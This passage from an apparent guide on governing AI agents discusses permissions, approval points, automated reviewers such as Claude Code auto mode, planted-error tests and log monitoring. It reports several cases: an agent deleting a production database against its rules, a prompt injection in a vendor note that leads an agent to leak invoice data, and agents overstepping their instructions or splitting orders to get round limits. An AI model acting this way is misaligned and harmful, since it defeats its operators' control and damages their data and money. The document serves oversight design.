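The level of human involvement limits an agent's autonomy, but not necessarily its action space, the set of actions it is able to take. An agent that must ask for approval before each order may still hold a password that would let it order without asking. The firm can restrict the action space in two very different ways.

An instruction is text that the model reads, such as "buy only from approved suppliers". The model usually follows it, but may misinterpret it or give more weight to other text it reads, such as emails, web pages and tool results. A permission is a rule that a program outside the model enforces. For example, the purchasing system can reject every order to a supplier that isn't on the approved list, however the model interpreted the instruction.

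IMDA recommends enforcing limits through fixed rules rather than instructions to the agent wherever a rule can express the limit, especially for high-risk actions. Tests that Google ran with Singapore's government show why. In one test, an agent talked to a malicious chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions, and the agent sometimes went to web addresses it had no reason to visit. A list of permitted sites would have blocked those visits. In another test, an agent helping citizens apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need, sometimes because it treated everything it had as required.

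The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 was above all a failure of permissions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jeremy Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the database in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, which hosted the data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. If the list was accurate, the agent's instructions contained those rules but didn't prevent the deletion, although a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

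Several limits on the agent's permissions could have prevented the loss. The agent was working in the staging environment, so it didn't need a key that could change the production system. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, which dates the deletion to 24 April, the key also allowed many kinds of action. A key restricted to its intended job would have been much less dangerous in the wrong file. The same call could also destroy the backups, so PocketOS lost its means of recovery along with its data.

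Crane blames systemic failures at both Cursor and Railway, but his own company had also left a powerful key where the agent could access it. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that PocketOS has its data back. Railway has since patched the old access point that the agent used, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

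A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, works within much tighter permissions. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and account numbers, so nobody can trick it into revealing that data. IMDA presents the case without test results, and Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, but the design doesn't depend on the model behaving correctly.

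Instructions are still necessary for matters that no fixed rule can capture. The wholesaler can't easily write a program that detects when an email would offend a supplier it has worked with for twenty years. It can instead tell the agent to be courteous and accept that the agent will sometimes get the tone wrong.

### Limits for the purchasing agent

The wholesaler can use its staff's permissions as a starting point for the agent's. IMDA suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the buyer for cleaning products can sign orders of up to $5,000, she can let the agent sign orders only up to that amount.

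The firm spends about $100,000 on a normal working day, or 50 orders at $2,000 each. It could build the following limits into its purchasing and accounting systems:

| Limit | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers only | Orders to a fake shop or a firm that nobody has vetted | An approved supplier that overcharges |
| $5,000 an order | A single huge mistake, such as 2,000 cartons instead of 200 | 400 unneeded cartons at $9.90, or one large order split into several |
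| $150,000 a day | A fault that places orders all night | Up to $150,000 of bad orders a day |
| No power to change bank details | Redirecting payments after a forged email from a "supplier" | A clerk who changes the details because the agent forwarded the email |
| Ordering kept separate from payment | Payment for goods that nobody ordered or received | Useless goods that the agent ordered and the supplier delivered |

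The daily cap of $150,000 is 50% above normal spending, which leaves room for busy days. With a cap of $105,000, the agent would keep stopping on ordinary days, and staff would soon get used to raising the cap. A faulty agent could still waste the whole $150,000 in a day, not just the extra $50,000. The firm's loss also depends on how quickly it detects the fault. If nobody noticed for three days, the agent could place $450,000 of bad orders.

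Splitting orders is the easiest way around the $5,000 limit, and an agent could do it without intending to evade the rule. If the system rejects an order for $9,800, an agent trying to keep the shelves full may place two for $4,900 each. The wholesaler can prevent this by applying the limit to the week's total for the same product or supplier.

None of the five limits catches a small overpayment. If the agent paid 4% too much on every order, the firm would lose $80,000 a month without any order looking unusual. The firm should compare prices with a fixed reference, such as the price a buyer agreed at the start of the year, rather than with the last price paid. A rule against paying more than 10% above the last price would help, but it would still allow five increases of 10%, which would take a carton of detergent from $10 to $16.11.

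Separating ordering from payment is an old precaution against employee fraud. One person orders, and another pays only if the invoice matches both the order and the goods received. It works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or join in the same fraud. If the wholesaler gave both jobs to agents running on the same model, as in Anthropic's shop, it would lose much of that protection. An ordinary program can match invoices to orders, and a clerk can look at those that don't match. The clerk should also call the supplier on a number already in the firm's records before changing any bank details.

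Before using the agent, the wholesaler should try to break each limit. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to check that the restrictions work. The consultancy Knovel did this for City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose agent answers staff questions about the business. Testers logged in with accounts restricted to one area and asked indirect questions about data from other areas, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

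A tester at the wholesaler could tell the agent to place an order for $5,001. If the agent declines, she has tested only the instruction. To test the permission, she has to send the order directly to the purchasing system and see whether the system rejects it.

### What formal work proves about guardrails

The agent can choose its own steps within these limits, an arrangement called framed autonomy. Calvanese and colleagues call a set of prescribed steps an operational frame, and a set of rules about what agents must, may or must not do a normative frame. The wholesaler's five limits are normative, so the agent could still split the detergent order in a way nobody foresaw.

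Frames can apply to a type of agent, a process or a whole organisation, and a firm with several agents has to translate frames from one level to another. If the wholesaler ran three purchasing agents under its daily cap, it could give each $50,000 or have all three draw on a shared total. Separate shares would sometimes stop one agent while another still had money to spend, but they would limit the damage if an attacker took control of one agent. Calvanese and colleagues count this as an advantage of local limits.

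De Giacomo and colleagues prove several results about frames of this kind. They describe each agent by its strategy, a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of the process. The organisation can define a set of allowed strategies, called the guardrail, but it can't dictate the agent's strategy.

A goal is enforceable if some strategy achieves it whatever anyone else does. "Never pay more than $11 a carton" is enforceable because the agent can always decline to buy. "Never run out of detergent" is not, because every supplier might run out at once. An algorithm can determine whether a goal is enforceable if somebody has written the goal and the process in a formal logic. Even when a goal isn't enforceable, there is always a best-effort strategy, meaning one for which no other strategy succeeds in all the same situations and in others as well.

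The guardrail also makes it possible to detect a breach without knowing the agent's reasons. The agent has complied as long as at least one allowed strategy could have produced the history so far. The first action that rules out every allowed strategy is the breach, and the agent that took it is responsible. This method is useful for an AI agent whose explanations may be unreliable, and it applies equally to human staff. By itself it only reports breaches, but a harness could run the same test on each requested action before carrying it out.

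In the worst case, the computing time needed to build such a monitor grows like 2 to the power of 2 to the power of *n*, where *n* reflects the length of the written rules. For *n* = 3 that is 256 steps, and for *n* = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. Once the monitor exists, checking a history takes time proportional only to the history's length. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that real cases are often much easier than the worst case, and that good tools exist for a closely related problem. They leave open whether their methods would run fast enough in practice.

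A perfect guardrail can still permit behaviour that the firm dislikes. In one example, a traveller claims expenses and labels each trip as customer-facing or internal, a label that the process can't verify. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing trips, and a manager decides on internal ones. If everyone pursues their own goal as well as they can, the traveller breaks no rule by sending well-documented claims to the handler and poorly documented ones to the manager, who might approve them anyway. The two orders for $4,900 would also break no rule if the wholesaler had limited only the size of a single order.

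The proofs also leave out costs and incentives, and they assume that every agent can observe the full history. But the wholesaler's purchasing system may have no record of a phone call in which a buyer promised a supplier more business. For a firm of its size, this work is probably useful in practice mainly for sorting its rules into those a system can guarantee and those an agent can only try to meet.

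### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue against developing fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they rank systems by how much the model controls, from programs in which its output has no effect on what happens next to agents that write and run new code. They assess the benefits and risks at each level and find that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They see no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify the danger, and prefer systems over which people keep some control.

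In 1980, US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems. An automatic system built to respond quickly might not have waited for that check.

Petersson, by contrast, advises large companies to let an AI run a copy of their business alongside the real one, to see how close they are to being replaced. He expects companies with almost no human staff to undercut existing ones. If he is right, a firm that refuses to delegate may lose business to one that delegates. But his own company's trials are poor evidence that full autonomy already works, because the SFGate reporter who visited the San Francisco store found that people still had to approve the agent's decisions.

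Another reply is that human control may not add much safety. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and the people watching may stop paying attention. The 1980 alarm is evidence for independent checks, but some of those can be automatic. A purchasing system that rejects a $6,000 order does so as reliably at night as during the day. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that a fixed rule catches only the errors its author foresaw, whereas the people in 1980 recognised that the alarm made no sense.

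The argument applies much less to the wholesaler's agent, which can't exceed its enforced limits even when nobody is watching, than to agents whose limits exist mainly in their instructions. For example, Andon Labs gave the agent in its San Francisco store a corporate credit card and internet access. An agent with both can buy almost anything a person could, unless the card itself has a limit.

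## Choosing which actions need approval and who gives it

The wholesaler's limits block an order for $6,000, but they allow a $2,000 order for stock that nobody needs. To catch some of these unneeded orders, the firm can add approval points, where the agent must wait for a decision before it acts. A person usually makes the decision, but a fixed rule or a second AI model can also do so. Recent evidence suggests that people who approve an agent's actions one by one let many of the dangerous ones through.

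### Where to put the approval points

The strictest policy requires approval for every action. A buyer whose agent handles 1,000 orders a month, with seven tool calls for each, would get 7,000 requests a month, including one for every stock check. If she approved only the finished orders, she would get 1,000 requests, but she would discover an early mistake only after the agent had based the rest of the order on it.

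In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, either at the end of a task or at intermediate points chosen with a mathematical model to minimise the total time. With intermediate checks, people finished 13.5% sooner, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. But the agents of 2025 made many mistakes, and with more reliable agents, fewer intermediate checks would be worth the time they take.

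A firm can also have someone approve a plan. On Monday, the agent might propose to switch to a cheaper brand of paper towels and split the detergent between two suppliers. Once the buyer approves, it can place the week's orders without asking again. One decision covers many actions, and the buyer can see how they fit together. The harness should still stop the agent if it departs from the plan, for example because a quote has changed since Monday.

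However, a plan can be convincing but wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. People involved in planning and execution could repair weak plans and correct errors. But in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse, and plausible plans misled people into trusting wrong results.

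Another policy is to require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The agent could then delete a draft order freely but would need approval for a twelve-month contract. This policy can fail when harm builds up from steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule. Similarly, a buyer may miss a large order that the agent has split in two unless the request also shows the week's total for that supplier.

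Finally, the agent can ask when it is unsure. This causes few interruptions, but the agent has to recognise its own uncertainty, and one that has invented a stock figure may not ask. "Risky" is also a vague standard for when to ask. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model classify 125 coding actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but the wholesaler would do well to give its agent specific triggers, such as an order for a product it has never bought before.

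Approvers can also be allowed to change a proposed action, rather than only accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms of approval on Amazon's platform for agents. In one, the user confirms a proposed action, and in the other, called return of control, the user can first change its details or add information. With return of control, a buyer could reduce an order from 400 cartons to 200 instead of rejecting it and waiting for a new proposal.

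### Rules, people and automated reviewers

A fixed rule takes little effort to apply and is consistent, but it catches only the problems its author foresaw. A buyer can recognise others, though she is slow and gets tired.

An automated reviewer is a separate program or model that allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run. It often combines fixed rules with a model that judges whatever the rules can't settle. One well-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it works like this:

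1. Fixed rules let through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo.
2. A model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If it decides to block, it considers the same action again, this time reasoning in writing.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

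The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the second look raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A reviewer at the wholesaler could make the same mistake by treating "keep the shelves full" as permission to buy a year's supply.

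*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that it missed considerably more than 17%, partly because it didn't check edits to files. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which it will do. Similarly, an order for 200 cartons is sensible with 90 in stock but wasteful with 900, so the wholesaler's reviewer needs the stock figure and should get it from the database instead of from the agent.

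### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of people and an automated reviewer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

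The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

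| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the automated reviewer, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones a firm needs a second line of defence to catch.

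Anthropic also published data from ordinary use, in which users rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presented. A low rejection rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If 990 of the wholesaler's 1,000 orders are sound, a perfect buyer rejects only 1%. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, but the size of the gap suggests that people read plans more carefully than single requests.

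Anthropic then looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

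Users chose the mode themselves, so this comparison is weaker than the trial. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, the manual sessions include more work where a mistake would do serious damage. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

### How well the result applies to a buyer

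Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the trial to support making auto mode the default, which it now is on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This commercial interest is a reason to replicate the trial, though a small bias in the design seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 75 percentage points.

The testers' situation matters more. They weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. The task was coding, where even a short command can be hard to interpret, whereas a buyer who has ordered detergent for ten years would probably notice a price of $115 a carton. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, the kind that auto mode is built to block. Detecting an order that costs 4% too much is a very different task. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026)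 accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Older research gives some reason to expect the buyer to check more carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it, and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in what they were judging. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that how strong the bias is seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

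Even experts may defer to an agent, however. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts each analysed data with an AI agent. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

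Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, so this isn't independent confirmation. Both choices were defensible, so the analysts made no mistake by following the agent. The wholesaler's buyer faces many decisions like this, such as whether to split the detergent order. The trial suggests that the agent will settle most of them, and that her own account of her decisions may not show this.

### Tired reviewers and uninformative screens

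Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. It differs from automation bias, which can affect a buyer on her first order of the day. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, a sign of fatigue. But they missed about 83% even early on, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of their misses. Shorter shifts would help the buyer only a little if she didn't look closely even at the start.

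Approval fatigue may go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests can lead reviewers to approve by reflex well before a specific failure gets through. Until a failure does, the wholesaler's records would show that the buyer approves every order on time.

People also turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information about what the action would do. The two groups overlap slightly. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

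Better information helps. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests in email, document handling and procurement. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
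| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the barest screen, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the volunteers made only 12 decisions each and people soon learn to look for trouble when half the requests are unsafe. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. For the detergent order, the buyer's screen should therefore show the stock level, the last price, every quote and the week's total with that supplier, followed by one sentence on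 what her approval will do.

### Ten faulty orders a month

Suppose that 10 of the wholesaler's 1,000 monthly orders are faulty. If a buyer reviews all 1,000 and catches faults at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, she will stop one or two of the faulty orders and approve the other eight or nine.

The firm could instead use fixed rules to select 100 orders for her to review, such as those with a changed price, an unusual quantity or a new product. Suppose these include six of the ten faults. She would then review five orders a day instead of 50, and one in 17 would be faulty instead of one in 100. If she catches half of the faults she sees, she would stop three. At 33 seconds per decision, as with the best of the four screens, the reviews would take less than an hour a month, so she could spend several times as long on each.

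The 50% is an assumption, but reviewing the selected orders stops more faults as long as she catches at least 23% of those she sees. The conclusion depends more on the rules. If they selected only two of the ten faulty orders, she could stop at most two, however careful she was. Even when they select six and she stops three, seven faulty orders still go out: four that the rules never selected and three that she approved.

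Turan simulates this trade-off with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 72% of actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation assumes this rate of fatigue, so the result isn't evidence of how fast real people tire. The failure rates are also high partly because Turan chose a difficult set of actions. But even if real reviewers tire differently, unnecessary requests can still use up attention that the dangerous ones need.

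An automated reviewer can check all 1,000 orders. If it performed as auto mode did on Anthropic's real cases, it would stop about eight of the ten faults and wrongly block about four good orders. Nobody has shown that a model checks orders for catering supplies as accurately as it checks shell commands, so the wholesaler shouldn't count on those figures before testing its own reviewer.

Companies that use auto mode tend to combine approvers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, gives examples. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, prohibit the most dangerous commands and let the automated reviewer judge the rest. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the reviewer approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action himself when he works on production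 systems.

The wholesaler could divide its approvals in a similar way:

| Request | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| A repeat order at the usual price and quantity | Fixed rules |
| An order with a changed price, an unusual quantity or a new product | The automated reviewer first, then a buyer |
| A plan to move a product to another supplier | A buyer, who can edit the plan |
| A twelve-month contract | The head of purchasing |

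### Testing approvers with planted errors

The wholesaler can measure how well its approvers catch errors by planting some, much as Anthropic did. Someone creates a faulty order, puts it among the real ones and records whether the approver stops it. The purchasing system must cancel every planted order automatically, so that none reaches a supplier even if the approver lets it through.

If the firm plants 59 errors and the approver catches all of them, the firm can be 95% confident that the approver misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. An approver who misses 5% has a 0.95⁵⁹ chance of catching all 59, which is just under 5%, and one who misses more has an even smaller chance. With 58 planted errors the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest number that works.

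A stricter standard requires many more planted errors. Catching 29 out of 29 supports a miss rate below 10%, but supporting a miss rate below 1% requires catching 299 out of 299. If the firm wants to allow one miss and still support a rate below 5%, it must plan for 93 errors from the start. A good approver can also fail the test by bad luck, since one that misses only 2% of errors would catch all 59 less than a third of the time.

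Few people will get a perfect score, so it is more useful to estimate a buyer's catch rate. If she stops 30 of the 59, her true rate is probably between 38% and 64%, and the firm can use that range instead of the assumed 50%.

The details of the test affect the answer:

- The planted errors should resemble real ones, including small overcharges and duplicate orders. An approver that catches every order for 20,000 cartons may still miss one for 400.
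- Some should arrive late in the day, when the buyer is tired.
- The firm should also count how many good orders the approver rejects, since an approver that rejected everything would catch all 59.
- Planted errors must stay rare for people. Adding 20 a month to the buyer's 100 selected orders would raise the faulty share from 6% to about 22%, and she would become more alert than usual. At five a month, the test takes a year but gives a more honest result.

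An automated reviewer can go through all 59 in an afternoon on a copy of the purchasing system. The firm should repeat the test whenever the reviewer's model or instructions change.

It also helps to plant errors before the rules select which orders the buyer reviews. If the rules select only 30 of 50 orders with planted errors, the buyer never sees the other 20, so even a more careful buyer wouldn't catch them.

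### Whether to keep a person who catches little

Even if a buyer adds half a percentage point to what the automated reviewer catches, one reason for the wholesaler to pay for her time is that she can take responsibility for the orders. The law requires human oversight in some settings, and elsewhere suppliers and managers still want someone who can explain an order and correct it. People may also check more carefully when they have to answer for the result, and Anthropic's testers did not have to.

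Another reason is that the average catch rate is a poor guide to unusual cases. A buyer may know that a supplier kept the wholesaler stocked during a shortage and that dropping that supplier over $182 would be a mistake. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) argues that people matter most in decisions about relationships, such as which customer needs a phone call instead of another automated email. Bolling runs a company that sells relationship software, but the point is plausible. No planted command in the trial tested this kind of judgement.

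Critics reply that someone who is an approver in name only mainly takes the blame. When a bad order goes out, the record shows the buyer's signature, although somebody else chose the agent, wrote its instructions and gave her 50 orders a day to check. Her signature may also make the process less safe, because other people check less carefully when they believe she has reviewed the order.

The argument from unusual cases also has a weakness, because it relies on expertise that buyers may lose if they mostly approve proposals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which they matter most.

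Both sides are partly right, but they are partly talking about different jobs. Someone can be responsible for the purchasing process without approving each order. The head of purchasing can answer for the agent's limits, the choice of approvers and the results of the planted-error tests because she controls them. It is much less fair to hold a buyer responsible for an order she had 16 seconds to judge from a one-line description.

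A buyer's approval is worth keeping where she has the time and information to judge an order, can refuse it without a long justification, and catches a useful share of the errors planted to test her. If she catches only 5% of the errors in routine orders, the wholesaler should stop requiring her approval for them and assign her the contracts and supplier disputes instead. She should probably also place some orders herself, so that she can still recognize a good one.

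## Monitoring, stopping and reversing an agent's work

Even with sensible limits and careful approvers, some faulty orders will go out. The wholesaler then has to notice the fault, stop the agent before it repeats the mistake, and cancel the orders or pay for the damage. The wholesaler needs a record of what the agent did to do any of this, because nobody directed the agent's steps.

### What to record

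Suppose the agent orders 400 cartons of detergent for a warehouse that already has plenty. The cause could be a careless instruction, a wrong stock figure, a model update or a buyer who approved too quickly. Each needs a different repair, and a list of purchases can't show which one to make. A fuller log can:

| What to record | Example for the detergent order | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
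| Instructions | The exact text of the goal and rules that day | Whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one |
| Data the model received | Stock of 90 cartons, and every quote | Whether it chose badly or had wrong information |
| Actions and results | Each tool call, with its values and the reply | What the firm may have to undo |
| Permissions | The $5,000 limit and the approved suppliers | Whether a system should have blocked the order |
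| Approvals | Who or what approved, when, and what the screen showed | Whether a reviewer missed the fault |
| Model version | The model's full name, including its release date | Whether behaviour changed after an update |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs. It distinguishes logging built into the agent's own software, or harness, from logging at a boundary, such as the point where a request reaches another system. The wholesaler needs both, because the harness log contains what the model read before it placed an order, while the purchasing system's log contains every order that arrived, including any the agent placed with a password it had found. If an order appears in the purchasing system but not in the harness log, the firm should stop the agent at once and find out why.

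The agent must not be able to edit or delete either log. Logs also contain names, prices and private messages, so the firm should decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

### How process mining reconstructs what the agent did

Nobody will read 7,000 log entries a month one by one. Process mining is a set of methods that use such entries to reconstruct how a process ran. Each entry needs at least a case (here, the order number), an activity and a time. A program groups the entries by order number, sorts each group by time, and counts how often each activity directly follows another. From these counts, it draws a map of the paths that orders actually took.

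Suppose the map for one month shows that 930 orders went through a stock check, then a price check, then a purchase order. Another 58 included extra quotes, as the detergent order did, and the remaining 12 went out without a stock check. If the firm requires a stock check for every order, a method called conformance checking compares each path with that rule and flags those 12. A buyer who looked at any one of them alone might have noticed nothing wrong.

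In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran the same toy arithmetic problem 290 times through three agents: one to split it into steps, one to calculate, and a manager that was only allowed to delegate. In most runs, the manager did calculations itself, although its instructions prohibited this. A correct final answer would not have revealed the violation. The researchers suggest adding an explicitly empty list of tools to the manager's specification, which lacked one.

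The more cases the map covers, the rarer the faults it can reveal. If the agent takes a path in a share *p* of cases, the chance that the path never appears in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With 1,000 orders a month, the wholesaler has at least a 95% chance of seeing a given path that the agent takes at least 0.3% of the time. A fault that affects one order in 5,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a given month.

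*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated coffee shop in which four agents handled orders, stock, drinks and refunds. Eighteen practitioners generated 371 cases in a workshop. The mined log showed the ordering agent leaving out the step that calculates the total, and the barista agent handling similar orders differently, estimating the preparation time in 13 cases and skipping the estimate in four. 78% of the practitioners rated the view of such variants as most valuable, ahead of performance or compliance.

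Vu and colleagues work for SAP, which sells process-mining software, and they deliberately caused some of the failures. They measured whether people found the analysis useful, not whether it led to better decisions. But the experiment shows that ordinary process-mining tools can handle agents' logs. The wholesaler will find it harder to decide which variants matter, because an extra quote is the kind of initiative it wanted from an agent, while a missing stock check is probably a fault.

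Even a perfect log contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*. The wholesaler can see from its log that splitting the detergent order saved $182, but not whether phoning the regular supplier would have saved more. Logs often lack the agent's reasons too. Vu and colleagues note that some models produce no written reasoning, so an analyst can see that an agent skipped a step but not why. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

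### Signals that should raise an alarm

Process mining usually looks back over weeks, so the firm also needs alarms that work within minutes or hours. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency, suggested live monitoring of agents and alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour, in guidance from ASD (2026). For the purchasing agent, useful signals might include:

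- 65 orders in a day instead of the usual 50
- three requests in an hour that a permission blocks
- an order without a stock check
- an order with no matching entry in the harness log
- average prices more than 2% above the list that a buyer agreed in January

Tighter thresholds catch more problems but raise more false alarms. If orders arrived independently, the agent would place 65 or more in a day by chance about once every two months, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. A threshold of 55 would produce several a month, and staff would soon stop checking them. Real orders cluster before holidays and after price changes, so the firm should set the threshold from its own records.

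The signals also need different responses. An order with no matching log entry should stop the agent automatically, because someone else may be using the agent's credentials. A burst of orders could pause the agent until a buyer has reviewed them. Price drift can wait for a weekly review, which would catch an average overpayment of 4% after it had cost roughly $20,000.

### Can people step in at the right moment?

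Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise agents in real use. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which show whole tasks but only in one product. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's other customers, which covers many uses but shows each call in isolation. Anthropic had Claude classify the data because privacy rules prevented people from reading it.

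Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

Anthropic infers that users change their strategy as they gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

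The case against approving every action is strong, especially since Anthropic's paid testers later stopped so few dangerous commands. There is less evidence that intervening works better. The study counted interruptions but not the mistakes that people failed to interrupt, so the share of mistakes they caught is unknown. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks.

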